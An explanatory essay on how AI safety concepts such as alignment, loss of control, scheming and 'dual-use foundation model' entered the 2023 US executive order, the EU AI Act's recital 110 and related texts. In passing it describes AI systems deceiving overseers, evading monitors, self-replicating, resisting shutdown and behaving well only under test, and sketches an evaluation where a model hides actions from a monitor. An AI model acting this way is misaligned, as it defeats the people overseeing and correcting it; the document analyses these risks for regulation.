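# How AI safety ideas became legal terms

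## What a legal definition has to do, and what drafters had to work with

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable systems. For years its vocabulary was used mainly by researchers, philosophers and the readers of a few online forums. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the companies that build the largest AI models, and they needed words for the dangers they feared, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or one that deceives its operators. Many of those dangers now appear in legal texts under defined terms such as "dual-use foundation model", "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk".

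Drafters had no agreed glossary to work from. Researchers have not even agreed on which topics count as AI safety, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), although the field's leaders have gained influence with policymakers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone. Inspectors also can't always use a definition that works for researchers.

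### What a definition is for

Many statutes contain a section of definitions. Georgetown Law's *A Guide to Reading Interpreting and Applying Statutes* (2026) says that such a section suggests the legislature wanted a specific meaning, which may differ from the everyday one. In a safety law, the definition of the regulated model or developer determines whether the law applies to a company at all. The definition of the harm limits what the company has to look for, so the scope of a duty to "manage catastrophic risk" depends on how the law defines that phrase. The definition of an incident determines whether the company must report to the state when an engineer finds something alarming.

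The word "drug" shows why a legal definition can't always rely on everyday meaning. People could argue at length about whether caffeine or vitamin C is a drug. The US Congress avoided that argument by basing much of its definition on intended use. One way an article qualifies as a drug is that its seller intends it to treat or prevent disease. A company that sells green tea as a drink is selling food. If it prints on the box that the tea treats high blood pressure, it is selling a drug, and far stricter rules apply. An inspector can therefore decide whether the tea is a drug by reading the box.

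Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, set out what a legal definition needs. It should cover the cases that the law is about and leave out the rest. It should give a clear yes or no, in terms that a non-expert can follow at least in principle, and people should be able to apply it with little effort and the information they normally have. It should also remain usable as technology changes. Some of these requirements have constitutional force. The EU principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to know precisely what a rule obliges them to do. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett judged existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" by his requirements and found them much too broad and too vague. He advised lawmakers to stop using the term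 to define a law's scope, and to define instead the particular techniques, applications or capabilities that cause the risk.

A legal test can be clear and still miss what its drafters cared about. In the 1960s, states agreed in the Outer Space Treaty not to place weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". Soviet engineers then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them into orbit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this "governance misspecification", which occurs when drafters pick a stand-in for the thing they care about and the two diverge. The review's other examples include a 1990s US export rule for "high-performance computers", whose numerical threshold officials had to update six times within a decade.

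### Which texts bind

The legal effect of a phrase can depend on where it appears. Lawyers call the parts of a law that create duties, powers or rights its operative provisions. EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs giving the legislators' reasons. Recitals are not substantive law, as the British government's explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018) put it, but courts may use them to interpret ambiguous operative text. Drafters are supposed to keep normative language out of recitals, according to *Recital (EU)*, a glossary entry from EUPATI, a training body for patients. A danger mentioned only in a recital therefore imposes no duty on companies, though it may affect how a judge interprets an article that does.

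An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. The 2023 order on AI lasted until January 20, 2025, as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues record in Aspen Digital's collection of AI definitions. A bill is a proposal until the legislature passes it and, in the American system, the executive signs it or the legislature overrides a veto. California's SB 1047 passed both chambers in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Failed bills still matter to a history of wording because legislators return to the subject with new drafts, as California's did a year later with SB 53.

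Voluntary codes bind only indirectly. A company may decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but following it is a recognised way to show that the company meets the binding duties of the EU AI Act. Official guidelines are similar. The European Commission can reissue its guidelines far more easily than legislators can amend the Act, but Lenhart and colleagues describe how this flexibility leaves the companies concerned with less certainty.

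When lawmakers leave a term undefined, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Definitions* notes Congress sometimes does, the drafter's own understanding of the word does not settle its meaning. Killion (2021), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, traces how a provision passes from the drafter to committees and the floor of each chamber, and after enactment to the agencies, each of which may read it differently. If a dispute reaches court, judges often begin with ordinary meaning and may consult dictionaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation*, and they may disagree about whether a word is a term of art. *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, warns that courts sometimes assume the everyday sense without looking at evidence that the word is technical.

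This could be awkward for AI law, because most dictionaries define "alignment" in terms of straight lines and car wheels. Even a defined term can depend on undefined words. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks "competently", but Lenhart and colleagues point out that the Commission's guidelines don't explain what "competently" means.

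### The ideas from AI safety

**Alignment** is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we want. The word spread in the mid-2010s through the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) treats alignment as a matter of propensity, meaning whether a model tends to put its abilities to harmful use. It suggests looking for signs such as resistance to shutdown, or the pursuit of goals that neither developer nor user supplied. But no list of signs can cover every way a harmful tendency might show itself, and a model that can tell a test from real use can behave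 well in the test. The definition also leaves open whose intentions count when the maker, the user and the public want different things.

Alan Turing raised the prospect of **loss of control** in 1951, when he said that machines might at some stage take control. The term now covers any situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A regulator cannot wait for this to happen, so a usable test has to be based on earlier signs, and experts disagree about which signs count. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, faced this difficulty in a report on AI assurance. NTIA's *Glossary* for the report called the evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk and declined to discuss it in depth, because the AI agents of the time could not reliably carry out complex tasks on their own. Agents have since become far more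 capable, so that reason no longer applies.

**Scheming** is a narrower term for a system deceiving the people who oversee it in order to pursue its own goals. The researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote of "schemers" in 2021, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the word standard with a long report in November 2023, just after the US executive order. An evaluator can measure how good a model is at deceiving people, but showing that it is scheming also requires establishing its motive. Courts have inferred people's motives from their conduct for centuries, but they have no experience doing this with neural networks.

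**Misuse** is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. The word is an ordinary one with no inventor, but a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on the malicious use of AI did much to establish it in policy debate. Misuse is the easiest of these ideas for lawyers because it resembles a familiar crime, with a culprit, an intention and an instrument. It is harder to decide how much of the blame belongs to the model. A would-be poisoner can also consult a textbook, and Shevlane and colleagues remark that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. A tester therefore has to estimate how much further a person would get with the model than without it.

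In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave **existential risk** its usual definition, a threat that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. There are no past cases to learn from, only opinions. In a 2022 survey that Shevlane and colleagues cite, 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That result may persuade a legislator, but a company can't check a product against it. Shevlane and colleagues worked with "extreme risks" instead of existential risk, and suggested a scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An official can apply these numbers, but they leave out the permanence that set existential risk apart.

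### The vocabulary of 2021 to 2023

A set of more practical terms lies between these ideas and the statutes. The oldest is "foundation model". Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined it in the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It means any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Such models generally learn by self-supervision, which means they train on raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting missing words.

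The Stanford group chose the name "foundation model" with outsiders in mind. "Pretrained model" was accurate but would not convey to people outside machine learning how important the change was, and "language model" was too narrow. The group also considered "general-purpose model", which is close to the term EU legislators later adopted, but rejected it because it did not convey that these models are unfinished and need adaptation. "Foundation" also suggested that a bad base brings down whatever is built on it. The group added that nobody yet knew whether these foundations were sound.

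The term "dangerous capabilities" became prominent in May 2023 through a paper by Shevlane and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They listed nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the ability of a model to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. This was convenient for anyone writing a law, because assuming the bad intention, whether human or machine, leaves only the model's capabilities to test. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted alignment tests before anyone released such a model.

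Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples included helping a non-expert make biological weapons and evading human control. Shevlane and colleagues had already used "frontier" loosely for models that are near or beyond the best existing ones and differ from them in scale, design or abilities. A dangerous model that matches today's best would still be frontier AI in three years under Anderljung's definition, but not under Shevlane's. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) presents these definitions alongside others, including one from the British government that compares a model with the most advanced ones of its day. Definitions still vary, and *Frontier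 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to agents and robots built on frontier models, with no fixed threshold of computing power.

Anderljung and colleagues said their definition was too imprecise for regulation and devoted an appendix to the problem. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply, but nobody had a rigorous way to predict which planned models would turn out dangerous. They considered three approaches without recommending any outright. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, though the list might gradually expand. A threshold based on computing power would be simple and knowable in advance, but it would become outdated. Some of the group preferred to drop danger from the definition and cover any development that goes beyond existing capabilities.

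In the cases on record, researchers' ideas reached drafters through publications like these. Lenhart and colleagues trace SB 53's definition of "foundation model" to the Stanford report, without the technical detail about self-supervision. NTIA cites the same report for the wider use of the term. Schuett found that an earlier definition, that of AI in the US defence authorisation act for 2019, draws heavily on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

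The evidence is weaker for the language of control. The 2023 executive order contains the phrase "through means of deception or obfuscation", and Anderljung and colleagues had written "through means of deception and obfuscation" a few months earlier. The phrases differ by one word, but similarity alone does not show who borrowed from whom.

Online forums influenced the papers more than the statutes. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, both well known on the alignment forums, were among the co-authors of Shevlane's paper, and seven people co-wrote both that paper and Anderljung's. The papers also influenced the forums. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised people who talk to policymakers on which words to use and cited both papers as examples of usage.

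### The quarrel over "frontier"

Some writers object to the word "frontier." Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that Americans used talk of a frontier to justify conquest and exploitation, and that technology companies could now do the same. They point to firms that train models on copyrighted work with untested legal justification, and to Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour sorting violent and abusive material for OpenAI. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls for rejecting the term outright.

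The forum author knew that the word "frontier" had drawbacks. One person consulted for the post associated it with American colonial expansion, and the large developers had just named their industry body the Frontier Model Forum, so anyone who used the word might seem to be on their side. The post still recommends it for discussions of the most advanced models at a given moment, which were the focus of much of the policy work. It also notes that the word is well received in Washington, where it recalls Kennedy's "New Frontier". "Advanced AI" is more neutral, but anyone who uses it has to specify how advanced. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because EU legislators were already using it for a broader class.

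A statutory definition answers part of the objection to the word "frontier." SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, so the word's romantic associations do not affect which companies must comply. They may still affect which laws get written and how legislators picture the companies they regulate. The critics have a stronger case there, since the word was chosen partly because it appealed to politicians.

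## "Dual-use foundation model" in the 2023 US executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of it concerned civil rights, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. One section, on safety and security, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on potentially dangerous models, so the drafters had to say which models those were. The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines 33 terms. Alignment and loss of control are not among them. The closest entry is "dual-use foundation model", a category with five conditions:

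- the developer trained the model on "broad data";
- the model "generally uses self-supervision";
- it has at least "tens of billions of parameters", the numerical values that a model adjusts as it learns;
- people can apply it "across a wide range of contexts";
- it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

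### How the conditions work

The words about broad data and self-supervision closely follow the Stanford group's definition of a foundation model, and almost any large language model meets them. "Generally" is an odd word for a legal test because it describes a tendency, which leaves it unclear whether a model trained without self-supervision is outside the category.

The size condition excluded more models. "Tens of billions" of parameters sets no exact minimum, and NTIA, the agency that had to study openly released models under the order, read it as ten billion. NTIA conceded in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that this left many highly capable models outside its study. NTIA's *Recommendations* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out after the order and has too few parameters to qualify, yet beats the much larger Llama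 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and anyone can make a deepfake video on a personal computer. A model had to meet every condition to qualify, so small models were excluded even if they were dangerous.

The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" covers abilities that a model does not show on release. Developers and users can alter a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on a small set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than the original training and can bring out skills the model already partly has. A test of the model as released could miss them. The order doesn't say how cheap or quick a modification must be to count as easy, or who has to find it easy. If only the company that built a model has its weights (its parameters), the company's engineers can change the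 model but outsiders can't. Drafters of later bills reused the phrase despite this ambiguity.

Under the definition's closing sentence, a model still qualifies if users receive it with technical safeguards against its unsafe capabilities, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests or a filter on its answers. One practical reason for this rule is that people who download a model can remove superficial safeguards, as NTIA noted, and a thief who copies the weights can run them without the company's filter. Also, if a filter were enough to escape the definition, a company could add one and stop reporting, and the government would never learn whether the filter worked.

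The definition resembles the rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues, which assumes bad intention and tests only for ability. One drawback is that it treats a developer that spends heavily on safeguards the same as one that spends nothing. Safety work takes a model out of the category only if it removes the dangerous ability and makes it hard to restore.

### Weapons, cyberattack and evasion of control

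The order gives three examples of tasks that pose a serious risk. It introduces them with "such as by", so a model could also qualify because of a danger the order does not list.

The weapons example covers a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order doesn't specify whether a tester should compare the model's help with what a non-expert could do using a search engine, a library or some other baseline, and the choice could decide the result. The example doesn't cover a model that helps only trained virologists, though the general wording before it might.

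The cyber example covers only models that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against a wide range of targets. Writing a convincing phishing email would not be enough. Finding flaws also helps defenders, and elsewhere in the order Biden told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using AI, such as large language models, to find and fix flaws in government software.

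The last example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This is the order's version of the fear that AI safety researchers call misalignment, although the definition does not use that word. The definition describes only the model's conduct, so an evaluator can test for it without establishing the model's goals. For example, the evaluator can give a model a job that it can complete only by hiding an action from a monitor, then count how often the monitor misses the action.

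Because the definition leaves out goals, a model that can deceive people very well, but does so only when a tester tells it to, meets the description as fully as one that deceives on its own initiative. A badly misaligned system, meanwhile, might not deceive anyone. For example, an AI agent might misunderstand its task and delete a hospital's records in full view of its operators, faster than they can stop it. The operators would lose control for a time, but the agent would not have evaded it through deception or obfuscation. The wording is also a poor fit for a slower loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

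The clause's grammar doesn't make clear who is evading human oversight. A fraudster who used a model to hide transactions from a regulator would also be evading human oversight through deception. NTIA took the phrase to be about AI systems escaping human control, "for instance through deception, obfuscation, or self-replication". That reading makes the AI system the evader, but it also adds self-replication, which isn't in the clause, and treats the two required means, deception and obfuscation, as examples.

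Other parts of the order use different language for the same area. Its definition of AI red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would cover the hospital agent. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "self-replication or propagation". The list left out deception, although deception was part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A company could therefore report everything required under those headings without telling the government how well its model deceived people.

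### How "dual-use" changed its meaning

Export officials used the term "dual-use" long before anyone applied it to language models. They use it for goods and software with both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools or encryption products. Trade in these products is ordinary, and licences are meant to keep them from the wrong buyers.

Biologists gave the term a somewhat different sense, contrasting helpful and harmful uses regardless of who the user was. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, a committee of the US National Research Council wrote in 2004 about the "dual use dilemma" of biotechnology, in which the same experiment may help cure a disease or spread one. By 2012 the US government had a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health or national security.

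The executive order's attention to non-experts and public health puts it closer to the biologists' sense of "dual-use", but it moves further from the original idea. The definition doesn't require a beneficial or civilian use, unless wide applicability counts as one. A model that escapes its operators' control also doesn't fit the idea of two uses, because nobody is using it to cause harm. "Dual-use" had come to mean something like "very capable and possibly dangerous". The law firm Paul, Weiss told its clients in a 2024 memo, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, that dual-use models were "often colloquially called 'frontier AI'".

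The Commerce Department returned to the military sense of "dual-use" when it had to justify its reporting rule. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) first describes how dual-use foundation models could improve military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, and argues that the American defence industry must be able to integrate them. It then discusses the danger that adversaries or terrorists will use them. The department put military uses first because Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industry's ability to support national defence. A duty to report on products the military may need fits that law better than a duty to report on models that might deceive their developers.

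### What is known about the drafting

The best-documented outside influence on the order came from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation with a long history of defence work. On June 22, 2023, its president, Jason Matheny, testified to a House committee. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) urged Congress to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters respectively. In September, his colleague Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that security rules could begin at 10^26 operations. Both men had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. The order was issued six weeks after Alstott's testimony and set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

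In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in drafting the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Politico found that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, and a RAND spokesperson had described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was not neutral, since he accused the administration of regulating AI to censor speech and demanded documents from RAND.

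The letter also goes too far in asserting that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, wanted each frontier model to be independently assessed, much as the federal government reviews rocket launches, and suggested that models found insufficiently safe could be held back from release. The order's reporting section requires companies to hand over their own test results and gives the Commerce Department no power to stop a release.

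Politico also reported, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophes from AI. Sella Nevo, who directed a small RAND centre on biological and technological risks, objected to the story's "conspiratorial tone". He said that RAND had advised policymakers for decades and that his own centre had no direct part in the order. He added that the rules on protecting model weights had precedents in commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Those commitments also named weapons, cyberattack, tool use and self-replication as subjects for red-teaming, much like the order's interim list.

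Critics have also looked at White House officials. Ben Buchanan, an adviser on AI, came from a Georgetown University centre that got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Matheny had hired him under a law that lets the government borrow academics. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article is about his hiring and does not discuss the order's wording.

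This evidence suggests that RAND probably influenced the reporting rules, and the matching number is hard to explain as coincidence. The evidence that RAND influenced the definition is much weaker. The definition is in section 3, while the reports of RAND's drafting concern section 4, and neither testimony contains the phrases about deception or easy modification. There is no public record of who wrote those phrases.

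### A number in place of the words

Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports from any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The word "potential" extended the reporting requirement to models that nobody had trained yet, which raised the prediction problem that Anderljung and colleagues had left unsolved.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to consult the defence, energy and intelligence authorities, set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until those conditions were set, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A company can estimate the number of operations in advance from how many chips it will use, how fast they are and how long they will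 run.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could assist cyberattacks. It provisionally identified those models using the same 10^26 figure and a similar cluster requirement.

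The 10^26 threshold has no particular connection to deception, weapons or cyberattack. At least in RAND's version, it was chosen to exceed every existing system. Alstott called it "several times larger than any AI system made before". The threshold for biological data is presumably so low because a model trained only on DNA may be dangerous, but it is hard to see how such a model was trained on "broad data" or applies "across a wide range of contexts". Read strictly, the order required reports on some models that its own definition leaves out.

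### From guidance to revocation

NIST published secure-development practices for generative AI and dual-use foundation models in July 2024, the month they were due under the order. NIST's AI Safety Institute issued a draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Misuse covers the order's weapons and cyber examples, but not a model that evades control by itself.

NTIA's task was to advise the president on models whose weights anyone can download. It asked for public comments in February and released *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on July 30. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare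 it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Leading closed models could give early warning, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway".

The agency also publicly criticized the definition it had to use. Its *Recommendations* described counts of parameters and training operations as rough guides that progress in algorithms would make obsolete. It suggested ten factors to consider, including training data, the number of people using a model and the model's measured performance on particular tasks.

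Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, handled the reporting. It sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal repeats the order's definition in full but doesn't use it to determine who has to report. A company would have to notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The bureau would send questions about dual-use foundation models only after that notice, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological data.

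The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and stated in the Federal Register that the computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The rule therefore targeted future models. That was sensible if the purpose was early warning, but it left the official category of dangerous models with almost no members that had to be reported.

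President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the proposed rule. Three days later he signed another order directing senior officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June 2026 Trump issued his own order on the security of advanced AI, which used a different category from "dual-use foundation model". The think tank Third Way (2026) complained that guardrails for frontier models had by then been put up and taken down several times "simply by the stroke of a pen".

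### Whether any model met the definition

The order set up no procedure for deciding whether a particular model was a dual-use foundation model, and no agency is publicly known to have made a formal finding. Agencies had little need to, because the reporting duty depended on computing power. Days after the signing, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the term to models such as GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023). Alstott had told senators that existing models could help terrorists carry out biological attacks. If he was right, some models probably met the definition on the day Biden signed the order.

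The nearest thing to an official finding that a model meets the definition is a passing remark by NTIA. While explaining why parameter counts are a poor measure, NTIA mentions Llama 2 70B, "which does meet the definition". It offers no test of whether the model could deceive an overseer or help a non-expert build a weapon. Because the sentence is about size, NTIA may have meant only that 70 billion parameters is enough. It was more careful about Evo, a model for designing DNA, RNA and proteins, which it said "seems to fit most of the requirements".

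Taken literally, the remark about Llama means that a model could meet the definition with far less computation than the proposed reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. By the usual estimate, Meta trained Llama 2 70B with less than a hundredth of that amount. NTIA, which described the model as meeting the definition, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the threshold, are both part of the Commerce Department. The bureau may have assessed particular models using the answers to its survey, but it treats those answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

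## How a list of risks reached the preamble of the EU AI Act

Biden's order, which is no longer in force, told companies to test for risks that included self-replication and help with biological weapons. Much the same list appears in recital 110, part of the preamble of the EU AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. The final wording is on the *Recital 110* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

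The recital first gives the legislators' own account of "systemic risks", which include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have "so far identified the need to pay attention to". The first is "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The list continues with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

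As a recital, the passage imposes no duties, but it can affect how a judge or an official reads the Act's operative definition of systemic risk. If a company argued that the legislators did not have self-replication in mind, the Commission could cite recital 110. The company might answer that the legislators were only reporting what other governments had discussed, but that is a weak reading of the text because the words "in particular" tie the list to the legislators' own account.

 

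The recital does not name the international approaches, but its wording identifies two of them. The phrase about misuse and control comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which governments issued on November 1, 2023. Nearly everything after it comes from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published two days earlier. The G7 code reuses text from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of voluntary promises AI companies made that July. Tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, probably influenced those promises.

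In the table, bold marks words that were new or changed in the autumn of 2023 or in the recital.

| Risk | OpenAI, March 2023 | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 (first row: Bletchley, November) | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and control | "power-seeking" | "misuse"; nothing on control | "**potential intentional** misuse **or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent**" | Identical |
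| Weapons | "develop, acquire, or disperse" | "barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition" | "barriers to entry, **including for non-state actors**, for weapons development, **design acquisition**" | "barriers to entry **can be lowered**, including for weapons development, design acquisition" |
| Cyberattack | "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "**enable** vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use **can be enabled**" |
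| Tools | "Interactions with other systems" | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "the capacity to control physical systems **and interfere with critical infrastructure**" | Identical |
| Self-copying | "autonomously replicate and acquire resources" | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "**making** copies of themselves or '**self-replicating**' **or training other models**" | Identical |
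| Bias | "Harms of representation" | "bias and discrimination" | "**harmful** bias and discrimination" | Identical |
| Disinformation | "Disinformation and influence operations" | Not in the list | "**the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy**" | Identical |
| Chain reaction | None | None | "**an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community**" | Identical |

### From the G7 code to the recital

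The G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, began its "Hiroshima process" on AI in May 2023, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. In the resulting voluntary code, the G7 asks developers to test their systems and lists the risks to look for.

The EU drafters almost certainly copied this list. The item on chain reactions has the same 31 words in both texts, including the odd phrase "an entire domain activity". The weapons item is stronger evidence because both texts contain the same mistake, which two drafters are unlikely to make independently. The White House had written "design, acquisition, or use", and both the G7 text and the recital omit the first comma.

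An earlier draft is even closer to the G7 code. Recital 60m of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dated January 26, uses the G7's verb in describing the need to "devote attention" to the risks. The final text has "pay attention" instead, but the comma is missing from both versions. According to the Council's covering note, lawyer-linguists, who check the language of EU laws, would still revise the draft, and they may have changed the verb.

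Wherever the G7 had written of "systems" lowering barriers or enabling attacks, the EU drafters removed the word or rearranged the sentence, probably because the Act treats models and systems separately. According to another recital in the January draft, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The drafters also dropped "non-state actors" but kept "including", so weapons became one example of what lower barriers might allow.

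A more important change is that the recital leaves out the G7's statement that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". A developer that builds a model for defenders can cite the G7 code in support, but not this part of the recital.

The "international approaches" were partly the EU's own work. ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) reports that the Commission contributed to the code, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen subscribed to the G7 leaders' statement, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). The Commission also ran a public survey in October 2023 to inform the EU's position. A statement about the survey in EU Reporter described the AI Act's principles as an "inspiration for international approaches", and legislators later used the phrase "international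 approaches" in the recital. Influence may therefore have run both ways, and the identical wording cannot show who first suggested a given risk. The chain-reaction item has no American forerunner, and the code does not attribute it to any member.

### The sentence from Bletchley

The G7 code contains nothing about alignment or about people losing control of AI. For those topics, the EU drafters used the Bletchley Declaration, copying fourteen words from it.

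The British hosts had been using similar language for weeks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, listed two risks for the meeting to concentrate on, misuse and loss of control over advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, gave the same pair in *What does the future of AI look like?* These texts are a likely source for the declaration because they pair the same risks, though the wording differs.

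*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg article, quotes a draft of the sentence from October 16, two weeks before the summit. The draft already paired "potential intentional misuse" with "issues of control", but it explained the second by adding that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Negotiators replaced that explanation with "relating to alignment with human intent" in the final version. They also removed the word "dangerous", which occurs four times in the passages the article quotes and nowhere in the declaration.

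The draft was easier to turn into a test than "alignment with human intent", which names a property without describing any behaviour. Under the draft, an evaluator could check whether an AI agent gathers permissions its task doesn't require, or disables a monitor. "Human intent" also leaves out values, which the British paper had mentioned, so a system that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders would count as aligned. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, a researcher warned that key aspects of AI alignment "remain under-defined".

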